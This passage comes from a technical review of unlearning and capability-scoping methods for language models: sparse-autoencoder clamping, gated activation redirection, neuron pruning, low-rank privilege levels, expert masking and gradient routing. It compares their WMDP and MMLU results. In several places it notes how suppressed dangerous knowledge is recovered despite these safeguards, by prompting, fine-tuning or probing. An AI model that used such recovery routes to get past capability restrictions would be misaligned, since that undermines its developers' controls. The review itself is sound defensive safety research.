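Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, start from RMU, which trains a model so that its activations on the forget set move towards a random direction. They adapt it in three steps:

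1. They select the features most active on the forget set and those least active on it. The directions of each group span a subspace, one relevant to the topic and one irrelevant.
2. They train activations on the forget set to move towards a random direction inside the irrelevant subspace, while activations on the retain set stay close to the original.
3. They penalise any weight change that falls outside the relevant subspace.

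On the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, Dynamic SAE Guardrails lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 37.59% to 23.91%, compared with 27.13% for RMU. It also reduced accuracy in school-level mathematics less, from 43.75% to 42.08%, compared with 39.80% for RMU. Wang and colleagues also tested SAE steering, which scored zero in mathematics. But their version of steering used only one feature, so this comparison is weak evidence for Dynamic SAE Guardrails.

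*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model with LoRA to make the selected features less active on the forget set, again holding activations on the retain set in place. Its experiment is the most useful for judging side effects because it tests harmless knowledge in the same field. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, CRISP lowered accuracy on school and college biology from 76.81% to 74.13%, while RMU lowered it to 67.75%. CRISP also lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy more than RMU did. In Gemma-2-2B, CRISP again preserved more of the harmless biology, but RMU removed slightly more of the dangerous knowledge.

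This is some evidence that sparse features can separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology better than RMU does. But the biology test used only half of the questions in two MMLU subjects, and the advantage did not clearly extend to cybersecurity. There, the Llama model kept 53% accuracy on harmless computer science with CRISP and 55% with RMU.

### What the sparse features contribute

In a clamp, the SAE's encoder detects the subject and its decoder supplies the direction in which to push the model's activations. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction matters by detecting with the chosen features but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen ones. Unlearning became much worse in the newer Gemma model, but in the older one random directions worked about as well as the original ones. This suggests that the clamp on the older model worked mostly by disrupting the model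 whenever biology came up.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, do both jobs without an SAE. A small separate language model sorts the forget texts into clusters by meaning. For each cluster, the researchers record the main model's average activation at one layer. When a question arrives, the small model compares it with the clusters. If none is close enough, nothing happens. Otherwise the method averages the activations recorded for the matching clusters and removes the part that points along the average for the retain set. It rescales the result to get a vector v, and turns the current activation h away from it:

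h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

The constant α sets the strength, and the last factor restores h to its original length. The vector v is dense, meaning nearly all its entries can be non-zero, and the method uses no dictionary of features.

On Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. So sparsity is not necessary for a good score on this kind of test. Much of the protection for other abilities seems to come from the gate. In a separate test on facts about invented authors, applying one vector to every input reduced a 1-billion-parameter Llama's usefulness score to zero.

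The turn mattered as well as the gate. In the same series of tests, Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the turn with an instruction to refuse. This lowered the forgetting score from 0.68 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more forgetting. The score is based on the probability the model gives to the forgotten answers, which an instruction hardly changes.

At the opposite extreme, *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features only for detection. A small classifier monitors the features as the model writes, and when it detects the forbidden subject, the system answers "I don't know". The paper reports 0.00% accuracy on WMDP-Cyber for two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. This cannot be compared with a score near 25% from the usual scoring method. That method, described in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), takes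 the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, out of four, as its answer, so the model cannot abstain. Li and colleagues let the model write a reply and, like Delcourt and colleagues, counted a refusal as wrong, so their 0% measures how often the detector flagged the question.

Their work does show that people can inspect sparse features, which is a real advantage. Some harmless MMLU questions had triggered the classifier, and Li and colleagues traced several of these errors to a feature for openings such as "The correct answer is". The forget set was full of such phrases, so the classifier had partly learned to detect a style of answering instead of a subject. A dense vector could easily contain the same mistake, but it would be much harder to find there.

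A fair test of what sparsity adds would compare clamping SAE features with pushing along a dense direction, using the same model, questions and gate. Farrell and colleagues proposed a comparison of this general kind in 2024, but none of the later experiments above includes one. The case for SAEs currently rests on the ability to inspect their features and on the CRISP result for harmless biology. There is only weak evidence that using them makes models forget better than dense methods do.

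### How far the scores can be compared

The table gives accuracy in per cent before the intervention, after it, and with RMU. The figures within a row come from the same model and questions.

| Method | Model | WMDP questions | WMDP: before / after / RMU | MMLU: before / after / RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional clamping, first version (Khoriaty and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | All biology | 58.60 / 29.85 / 31.50 | 57.10 / 55.17 / 58.34 (four subjects) |
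| Dynamic SAE Guardrails (Muhamed and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B, chat version | 522 biology | 100 / 29.64 / 50.00 | 100 / 99.34 / 99.47 (305 filtered questions) |
| CRISP (Ashuach and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Half of biology | 68.29 / 30.93 / 34.54 | 61.15 / 60.28 / 59.50 |
| CRISP (Ashuach and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | Half of biology | 55.26 / 29.67 / 27.79 | 46.30 / 46.33 / 42.77 |
| Subspace projection (Wang and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B, chat version | Cybersecurity | 37.59 / 23.91 / 27.13 | 56.83 / 55.55 / 56.00 |
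| Gated redirection, no SAE (Turani and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B | Cybersecurity | 43.10 / 26.47 / 28.20 | 58.90 / 58.05 / 57.50 |

Most of the rows can't be compared with one another. The 29.64% for Dynamic SAE Guardrails is a share of questions that the original model reliably answered correctly, while the 29.85% for conditional clamping includes hundreds that it didn't. The baseline within a row also needs checking. For example, Turani and colleagues took their RMU figures from the paper that introduced WMDP and did not run RMU themselves.

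A model that guesses on all 1,987 cybersecurity questions will usually score within two points of 25%. The scores of 23.91% and 26.47% are therefore both consistent with guessing, and RMU's 27.13% is barely outside that range. When scores are this close to 25%, their ranking is very weak evidence of which method made the model forget more, and the damage to other abilities is more informative. The small models that Li and colleagues used also had little cybersecurity knowledge to forget, since they scored only about 32% to 33% before any intervention.

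A score near 25% does not show that the knowledge has gone. After RMU, the older Gemma model chose option A on 62% of the biology questions, so part of the fall in its score may come from damage to how it answers multiple-choice questions. If a model has to choose an option, a score far below 25% would be evidence that it still knows the answers, because it would need that knowledge to avoid the right option consistently.

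### Dangerous knowledge outside the listed features

Every method here that relies on SAE features assumes, without any guarantee, that the dictionary has features for the dangerous subject and that those features are active whenever the subject comes up.

An SAE can divide a concept among several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes separate features for commas and question marks with no general feature for punctuation, and notes that larger SAEs split concepts more. A deny-list of 20 features could therefore cover the topic of viruses well in a small SAE but miss most of it in a large one. A longer list could help, but Farrell and colleagues found that clamping 20 or 50 features harmed the model's predictions on web text more than clamping 10.

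Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific feature covers them instead. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows how this happens with a simple model. Let g be the direction for viruses in general and s the direction for smallpox, at right angles to each other, and suppose a text about smallpox produces the activation 2g + s.

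- One SAE represents this with two features, a virus feature of strength 2 and a smallpox feature of strength 1. Zeroing the virus feature leaves only s.
- Another SAE has a smallpox feature that points along 2g + s. It reconstructs the activation perfectly by itself, so the virus feature stays at zero. Zeroing the virus feature changes nothing, and a clamp that waits for it to become active never starts.

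Both SAEs describe the text equally well, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because it uses fewer active features. The smallpox feature in the second SAE carries everything the filter was supposed to catch, but it is too rare to be listed under the selection rule above. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise as dictionaries become wider and sparser. Narrow dictionaries, by contrast, tend to merge features that often occur together, so blocking one concept also damages the concepts merged with it.

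The SAE may have no feature for some knowledge, and a deny-list filter then lets that knowledge through with the reconstruction error. However good the forget set is, no selection rule can list a feature that the SAE never learned. This is a real risk with Llama Scope, the SAEs that Ashuach and colleagues used in their Llama experiments, because they reconstruct chemistry text poorly.

These gaps may help explain how *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) recovered 90 of 91 WMDP-Bio answers that a clamp had suppressed, even with the clamp still running.

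## Can neurons, experts or weight ranks be removed without losing the wanted skills?

Pruning deletes parts of the model itself, whereas clamping SAE features relies on a second network's description of the model. Pruning can remove single neurons or whole experts, or lower the rank of the weight matrices (the number of independent input patterns a matrix can respond to). This spares the wanted skills only if they are stored in different parts of the model from the unwanted ones.

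### Scoring the parts

The most direct measure of how much a neuron matters is its ablation score. To compute it, an engineer sets the neuron to zero, runs the model on some text, and records how much the loss changes. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Doing this on the retain set and the forget set gives each neuron two scores. The engineer then deletes the neurons that matter much more for the forget set and tests the pruned model on both sets.

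"Much more" can mean a large ratio or a large difference. The choice matters, as these invented scores show:

| Neuron | Loss increase on refunds | Loss increase on virology | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Infection | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.28 |
| Virus names | 0.001 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.039 |
| Delivery dates | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

If the engineer cuts the top two neurons ranked by the ratio, they remove the ones for virus names and infection. Ranking by the difference would instead remove the ones for infection and grammar, and losing grammar would ruin the refund chatbot. But the ratio puts a neuron that hardly matters at the top of the list.

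Pochinkov and Schoots applied this approach to language models in 2024 and called it selective pruning. They removed neurons based on how important they were for a targeted ability relative to the model's general performance, and found some specialisation in both the feedforward and attention parts. Scoring neurons individually can still be misleading, because if two neurons do the same work, deleting either one changes little and both look unimportant, even though deleting both would have a larger effect.

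Selective pruning is a deny-list method. An allow-list version needs no forget set, because it scores each neuron on the wanted task alone and deletes the lowest scorers. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used this version, with the score

s(u) = | average of (loss with u deleted − loss with u in place) |

Here u is a unit, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron. A language model has too many neurons to test one at a time, so for those experiments they estimated the score from the gradient, which says how the loss responds to a small change in each weight:

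ŝ(u) = | sum over the weights θᵢ in u of θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ |

One gradient calculation estimates a score for every unit. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the logarithms of the estimated and measured scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, which Michaud and colleagues also pruned.

### Skills that build on other skills

A developer who could train a narrow model from the start, only on customer conversations, would not need to prune. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how such training can fail. The input is a string of ones and zeros. Some digits are control bits that switch subtasks on. Each subtask is to compute the parity of its own few digits, meaning whether they contain an odd number of ones. When several subtasks are on, the network must give the parity of all their digits together.

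Suppose the digits for one subtask are 1011, which contain an odd number of ones, and those for another are 0110, which contain an even number. Together they contain five ones, so the combined answer is odd. A network that can already do both subtasks gets this by combining their answers, while a network that has never learned them has to discover all eight relevant digits at once.

The main experiment used 64 digits and four subtasks of four digits each, so the combined task depended on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the subtasks and the combined task together. Of these, 27 mastered the combined task within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million, although only a fifth of their examples were of that task. None of another 40 networks trained only on the combined task mastered it within 2 billion examples.

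Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. This fits the explanation that the first layer solves the subtasks and the second combines them.

Parity is an extreme case because a network gets no partial credit for getting some of the digits right. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large body of text. A refund chatbot probably does, because a few thousand conversations about parcels are unlikely to teach it English. If some narrow skills require broad training, a developer has to train a general model first and remove the unwanted skills afterwards.

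### Skills that share neurons

In a second experiment with the same kind of task, Michaud and colleagues tested whether pruning could remove an unwanted skill. They trained small networks on two separate families of subtasks, each with its own combined task, then pruned the networks to keep one combined task and, they hoped, lose the other. After pruning, they trained the networks for another 1,000 steps. This was too few to learn a combined task from scratch, so any skill that came back must have partly survived the pruning.

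Researchers pruned networks as hard as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill to 98% accuracy. A little training afterwards could often bring back some of the unwanted skill too. Certain neurons had high scores on most subtasks in both families. However, the result varied a lot with a network's random starting weights, and in some networks the same pruning did remove the unwanted skill. A developer therefore can't tell from the training data alone whether two skills will share neurons.

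Michaud and colleagues then tried to make the network easier to prune. They trained it further on the wanted task with an added penalty called the group lasso:

loss on the wanted task + λ × (sum over units u of ‖θᵤ‖)

Here θᵤ is the list of weights belonging to unit u, ‖θᵤ‖ is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons have weights (3, 0) and (0, 4), the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If one neuron has (3, 4) and the other has (0, 0), the penalty is only 5, even though the nonzero weights are still 3 and 4. Training with this penalty therefore tends to concentrate the useful computation in a few neurons and pushes the weights of the others towards zero. It also shrinks any weights that the wanted task doesn't use.

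After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more of the network without losing the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning. The training removed the unwanted skill without using any examples of it, which is what an allow-list method should do. But the networks were tiny and the two skills had no digits in common, whereas handling refunds and answering virology questions both rely on at least the English language.

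### Pruning compared with building a small model

The same study compared pruning with two other ways of making a narrow model: training a small one from scratch, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one's output probabilities. In one comparison, the wanted task was recognising handwritten even digits, and each method had to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network needed fewer examples than either alternative for a given final size, and only pruning could reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

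For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. Deleting neurons from the 1-billion-parameter Llama quickly raised its loss, but more training on Python brought the loss back down. The group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance. Overall, pruning the model directly and then retraining it was more efficient.

For a given final size, the pruned model also needed much less data than a model trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison counted only new data, so the pruned model had a large head start from keeping part of what Llama had learned in its original training. Michaud and colleagues call this result tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model. Still, developers who can download a general model do get this head start without having to do the original training themselves.

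Deleting random units worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores once the model had trained for long enough afterwards, which is bad news for scoping. In one run, Michaud and colleagues removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual stream's dimensions. By the time the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct group of Python neurons, or at least none that their score can find. The score partly explains the result, since it was nearly useless for the residual stream. But it was much better for neurons, and choosing neurons by score still gave no lasting advantage.

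Michaud and colleagues also did not test the digit or language models outside the narrow task, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so we don't know what else the pruned Llama could still do. It was smaller and good at Python, but it might have kept a good deal of its knowledge of chemistry. *FineScope*, which removes up to 35% of a model's parameters, likewise aims to make domain models cheaper to run, which doesn't necessarily make them safer.

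Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate circuits for separate tasks. If it is, it should be possible to transfer the circuits a job needs into a smaller model. If its abilities instead come from a single general algorithm, a narrow model that performs as well may be hard to make.

### The claim that neurons are mostly clean

Two groups argued in late 2026 that the field had been too pessimistic about neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. A neuron's activation in current models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each direction, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained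 unexplained.

On this view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things are generalising. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen, for example on whether to count weak activations, such as those of a Titanic neuron on stories about other voyages.

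*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons do to the model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector usually has a recognisable meaning.

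Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still mix meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The improvement is also smaller than it looks. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, but that was in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not directly comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself, which is a fairer comparison and still a very large change.

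If the optimists are right, an engineer could read a neuron's description before deleting it, without training an SAE or worrying about its reconstruction error. The deletion could still remove wanted skills, because a neuron with one meaning can serve many tasks. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama that adds the name "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Gospel writer. Deleting it to make the model worse at hacking would also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible.

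The same neuron shows how Cammarata and Michaud could both be right. It isn't specific to cybersecurity or religion, just as a neuron for closing brackets wouldn't be specific to Python or mathematics. Neurons may be sorted by concept while tasks draw on overlapping sets of concepts, but a mask for scoping needs neurons to be separated by task.

Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons mostly represent related concepts. Inc. Russia, reporting on their companion study of unlearning, adds that the neurons also help process other information, so trying to delete the fact completely can damage useful skills.

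Sparse activity does not mean that most neurons can be removed either. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units of computation. According to a summary of one of its results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This does not show that 92% of the neurons could be deleted outright, because a neuron that is nearly inactive on one token may be essential on the next.

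A neuron mask is most likely to work on a narrow skill with a small circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 of them are enough to control subject-verb agreement. Virology is much broader than subject-verb agreement, and controlling a behaviour through some neurons does not prove that the model can't produce it another way.

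Cammarata's account gives one reason to expect masks to work better in larger models. In a series of image models, the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models follow the same pattern, fewer neurons in a frontier model would serve both a permitted and a forbidden subject. Running the same pruning on models of several sizes and measuring the wanted and unwanted skills in each would test this.

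### Lowering the rank of the weights

Rauba and colleagues restrict a model without deleting any particular neuron. Their Nested Least-Privilege Networks replace a weight matrix W with a sum of simpler matrices, in a fixed order, and use only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each aᵢ is a row of numbers and each bᵢ is a column, so the product bᵢaᵢ is a matrix of rank one. Multiplying an input by this matrix gives bᵢ scaled by how well the input matches aᵢ. The number g is the privilege level.

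For a small example, take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

- the first has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and responds to the sum of the two inputs
- the second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and responds to their difference

| Input | Output at g = 2 | Output at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
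| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

At g = 1, a task that depends only on the sum works as well as before. The matrix no longer helps with a task that requires distinguishing (1, 0) from (0, 1), because it gives the same output for both. No prompt can change that while g stays at 1. Raising g to 2 restores the original matrix exactly.

Cutting the terms off an ordinary model ruins it, because it was never trained to run at low rank. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the factors. Each training step measures the prediction loss twice, once at full rank and once at a lower rank chosen at random, and minimises a weighted sum of the two. Training also learns the weights in this sum, with an extra term to keep them from shrinking to zero. The fine-tuned model predicts general text almost as well at most ranks as at full rank.

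That success both helps and hinders scoping. The low-rank model is trained to predict general text, so training pushes as much ability as possible into the first few terms, whether or not a deployment needs it. A version for the shop would presumably train the low ranks only on customer conversations.

### Who decides the rank

Rauba and colleagues divide privilege control into three parts. A monitor collects signals about a request, such as its wording or the user's role. An allocator turns these signals into a value of g, and an enforcer runs the model at that value. One model could then serve a customer at low privilege and a cleared chemist at high privilege.

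They tested several allocators on three tasks with adjustable difficulty: checking whether brackets balance, comparing the lengths of two strings, and finding a short string inside a longer one. The most efficient kind, gradual escalation, starts at the lowest rank and moves up a step whenever the model is too uncertain of its answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the rank in brackets. For gradual escalation, the rank is an average, and the figures are averaged over three accuracy targets.

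| Model | Task | Full rank | Lowest rank tested | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Brackets | 99 (2,048) | 87 (128) | 90 (240) |
| Pythia-1B | Length | 99 (2,048) | 96 (128) | 96 (128) |
| Pythia-1B | Substring | 100 (2,048) | 76 (128) | 89 (291) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Brackets | 99 (896) | 92 (56) | 94 (73) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Length | 99 (896) | 71 (56) | 90 (223) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Substring | 100 (896) | 78 (56) | 90 (178) |

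Most of these problems need only a fraction of the model's rank, and the hard ones fail first as the rank falls. This is useful for allocating computation but less useful for safety, because a dangerous question can be easy and a customer's question about overlapping discounts can be hard. An allocator that raises privilege whenever the model is uncertain would also give more privilege to a hard question about viruses, unless another part of the system forbids it. Lowering the rank also restricts some models less than others. A 1-billion-parameter Llama still scored 96% to 98% on all three tasks with 6% of its full rank.

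Removing a model's skill in one subject means lowering the rank of some weight matrices and not others. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen, a few reductions to single matrices hurt particular subjects, and reducing the matrices that write back to the residual stream usually had the largest effect. Rauba and colleagues then searched for combinations of reductions. The search started from the 20 most promising matrices, added one reduction at a time and kept the eight best combinations at each step. Its score rewarded low accuracy on the subject to suppress and heavily penalised any loss of more than one percentage point on a subject to preserve.

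The search found many different settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, while largely preserving the other subjects. This is better evidence for scoping than the bracket experiments, because the settings restrict the model by subject and not just by difficulty. But a search over so many combinations can find some that happen to suit the exam's questions, so these settings need testing on new questions and in open-ended conversation. Preserved performance in subjects such as physics and computer science is also little evidence that the model can still write a polite letter.

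### Does a lower rank remove the ability?

Rauba and colleagues tested whether a lower rank removes an ability or hides it. They told Pythia-1B to ignore the bracket problems and write a poem about the moon, then trained a linear probe to read the correct answer from the last layer's activations. At ranks of 512 and above, the model did not give the answer, but the probe still recovered it almost as often as the model normally got it right. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did barely better than guessing.

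In this case the instruction hid the ability, and the very low rank seems to have removed it. But this was a single toy task, and at those ranks the model could no longer solve the problems under a normal prompt either. Rauba and colleagues did not report the same test for the Qwen model that had lost only chemistry, which is the case that matters for scoping. A linear probe on the last layer could also miss information that is in an earlier layer or is encoded nonlinearly.

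Lowering a matrix's rank shrinks the set of functions it can compute, but the rank alone isn't enough to determine which skills depended on the lost functions. The residual stream also carries information around each block, so a later block may be able to compute what a restricted one no longer can. Rauba and colleagues accept that computation may span several layers and that restricting one may leave part of an ability in place.

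The paper is inconsistent about how much protection this gives. It first claims that repeated querying and prompt search cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the system grants more privilege, but elsewhere says that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover it. The experiments fit the second claim better. The design is also deliberately reversible, so anyone who controls g can restore the full model. A developer who wanted to release the weights could delete the unused terms first, though further training might still bring the ability back.

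### Masking experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feedforward part is already in pieces that a designer can switch off. The router scores the experts for each token, and the block adds up the outputs of the best few:

output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … , over the chosen experts only

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the weight the router gives it. A mask can set an expert's output to zero after the router has chosen it, which removes its term from the sum. Or it can exclude the expert before the router chooses, so the router picks the next best one. The second method does less harm to the wanted tasks, but the replacement may also supply some of the unwanted knowledge.

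A bigger obstacle is that experts are not subject specialists, partly because of how these models work. Routers select experts separately for each token in each block, so a sentence about viruses passes through many experts. Developers also usually train these models to spread the work fairly evenly, since idle experts waste hardware. If a block has 64 experts and uses 8 per token, even use means that each expert handles one token in eight. If one token in a thousand is about virology, an expert that handled only virology would be idle almost all the time, which the balancing discourages.

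Knowledge of virology could still be concentrated in a few experts that also do other work. But each expert contains many neurons, and Cammarata finds roughly the same proportion of single-purpose neurons in mixture-of-experts models as in ordinary ones. If Cammarata is right, removing a whole expert would also remove many unrelated skills. An engineer would then do better to remove individual neurons inside the experts, although some of those neurons would still serve several tasks.

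Delcourt and colleagues have proposed restricting the router instead. The router normally chooses experts anew for every token. The team began exploring whether a system could choose experts once, after the model reads the system prompt, and keep them for the rest of the conversation. A shop's prompt about deliveries and refunds would select one set of experts, and the model would have to use the same set if a visitor asked about viruses.

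Fixing the routing is attractive because it needs no forget set and no retraining. Delcourt and colleagues say they have not tested it enough to know whether it would meaningfully reduce unwanted abilities or harm the wanted ones. It may not remove an unwanted ability such as virology, because if experts don't specialise by subject, whichever ones the prompt selects may still hold enough knowledge of it between them. It may also harm wanted abilities, because a refund conversation contains names, dates, prices and apologies, for which the router would normally choose different experts. The model would also answer off-topic questions badly instead of refusing them, so Delcourt and colleagues would combine fixed routing with a method such as circuit breakers.

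All of these methods have to work with whatever arrangement of skills ordinary training produced. Inc. Russia reports that Shone and Dunlap see more promise in architectures and training methods that isolate categories of knowledge from the start.

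## Can training confine a capability to parts that can later be removed?

A developer who trains a model from scratch can reserve some neurons for virology, steer what the model learns about virology into them, and delete those neurons after training. Because the steering happens during training, these methods are for companies that train models, not for those that download finished ones.

The main alternative is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted material, such as virology papers, out of the training data so that there is nothing to remove later. But filtering depends on labels that mark which documents to leave out, and a developer who wants one version of the model with virology and one without has to train twice.

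### Routing the gradients

Training on a piece of text has two stages. In the forward pass, the model uses its weights to predict each next token. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the layers, computes a gradient for each weight, and uses it to adjust that weight. Normally, any text can change any of the weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes, depending on the text. In simplified code, the forward pass becomes:

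```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks_for_this_text):
    out = layer(x)
    x = mask * out + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(out)
```

The function `stop_gradient` makes the backward pass treat a number as a constant but leaves its value unchanged, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the mask. Where the mask is 1, training proceeds as usual. Where it is 0, no gradient passes back through that output, so the text does not change the weights that produced it. For a virology paper, the developer would set the mask to 1 for the reserved neurons and 0 for the other neurons in the same layers. For other text, the mask would be 1 everywhere.

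Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. Their forget set was every story with a word such as "tree" or "forest" in it, about a fifth of the total. The procedure had three steps:

1. Expand: add 64 new neurons to each of five layers.
2. Route: train from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the forget set, the new neurons learn normally, while the original neurons in those layers learn less or are even pushed the wrong way. The word "tree" gets the full treatment, "bird" a milder one and "the" almost none.
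3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train for a few steps on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

When the researchers labelled only some of the forget stories, routing raised the loss on forget stories more than data filtering did. It also made the model worse at the retain stories, especially when they routed more text.

Some sample stories suggest that part of the higher loss came from damage to the model's general writing ability, beyond the intended removal of tree stories. Given an opening about a big oak tree, neither model could write about a tree. The model trained without tree stories still wrote fluently about a shiny character called Bob who goes to the shop for thread, while the routed model, after the deletion, wrote broken English about a "tall Chir" and an ostrich.

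### Absorption

The reason to route the virology papers, rather than use the same labels to filter them out, is that the labels will miss some. A filtered model learns from every missed paper in the ordinary way, with all its weights. In a routed model, much of what the model learns from the missed papers seems to end up in the reserved neurons anyway, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

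The proposed explanation is that the labelled papers first teach the reserved neurons features useful for virology in general. Those neurons stay on during the forward pass for unlabelled papers, so they help predict their text too. Because the prediction is already good, the other neurons have little error left to learn from.

The gradient on a model's score for the correct next token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the next word in an unlabelled paper is "capsid", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 without the reserved neurons and 0.9 with them. The reserved neurons then reduce the gradient from 0.8 to 0.1. The general weights still learn something from the paper, but the gradient is an eighth as large.

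Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, " California", to one dimension of the residual stream in a model with 303 million parameters. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

The researchers also routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Virology text showed the greater harm only after some further training had repaired the general damage. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, and 0.03 above it on web text. The gap was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the deletion had affected more than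 those words.

Absorption requires the reserved part to be on when the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own expert and runs only one expert per text. An unlabelled tree story therefore goes to the general expert, which has to learn about trees itself because the tree expert is off. In the stories experiment, deleting DEMix's tree expert removed knowledge of trees only when every forget story had a label.

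### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. In every block they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the feedforward neurons for the unwanted subject. They then sort the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Reserved part during the forward pass | Weights that learn |
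|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | Off | General only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

Switching off the reserved part for some of the wanted text trains the model to work without it, which should reduce the damage when the developer deletes it. Most of the wanted text does not need labels. Shilov and colleagues treated 90% of it as unlabelled in the larger of their two experiments.

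The method also blocks learning at a different point. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, while Selective Gradient Masking computes every gradient normally and then discards those belonging to the general weights. To see the difference, take one general neuron with an input of 2, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Its activation is 6 and it adds 3 to the output. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit added to the output. The gradients are then:

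| Gradient for | Ordinary training | Masking the activation's gradient | Masking the weights' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Incoming weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input, passed back to earlier layers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Masking the activation's gradient causes two problems. A general neuron's outgoing weight still learns from the forbidden text. Earlier layers also lose part of their learning signal, so even the reserved neurons there learn from a distorted gradient. Masking the weights' gradients avoids both problems.

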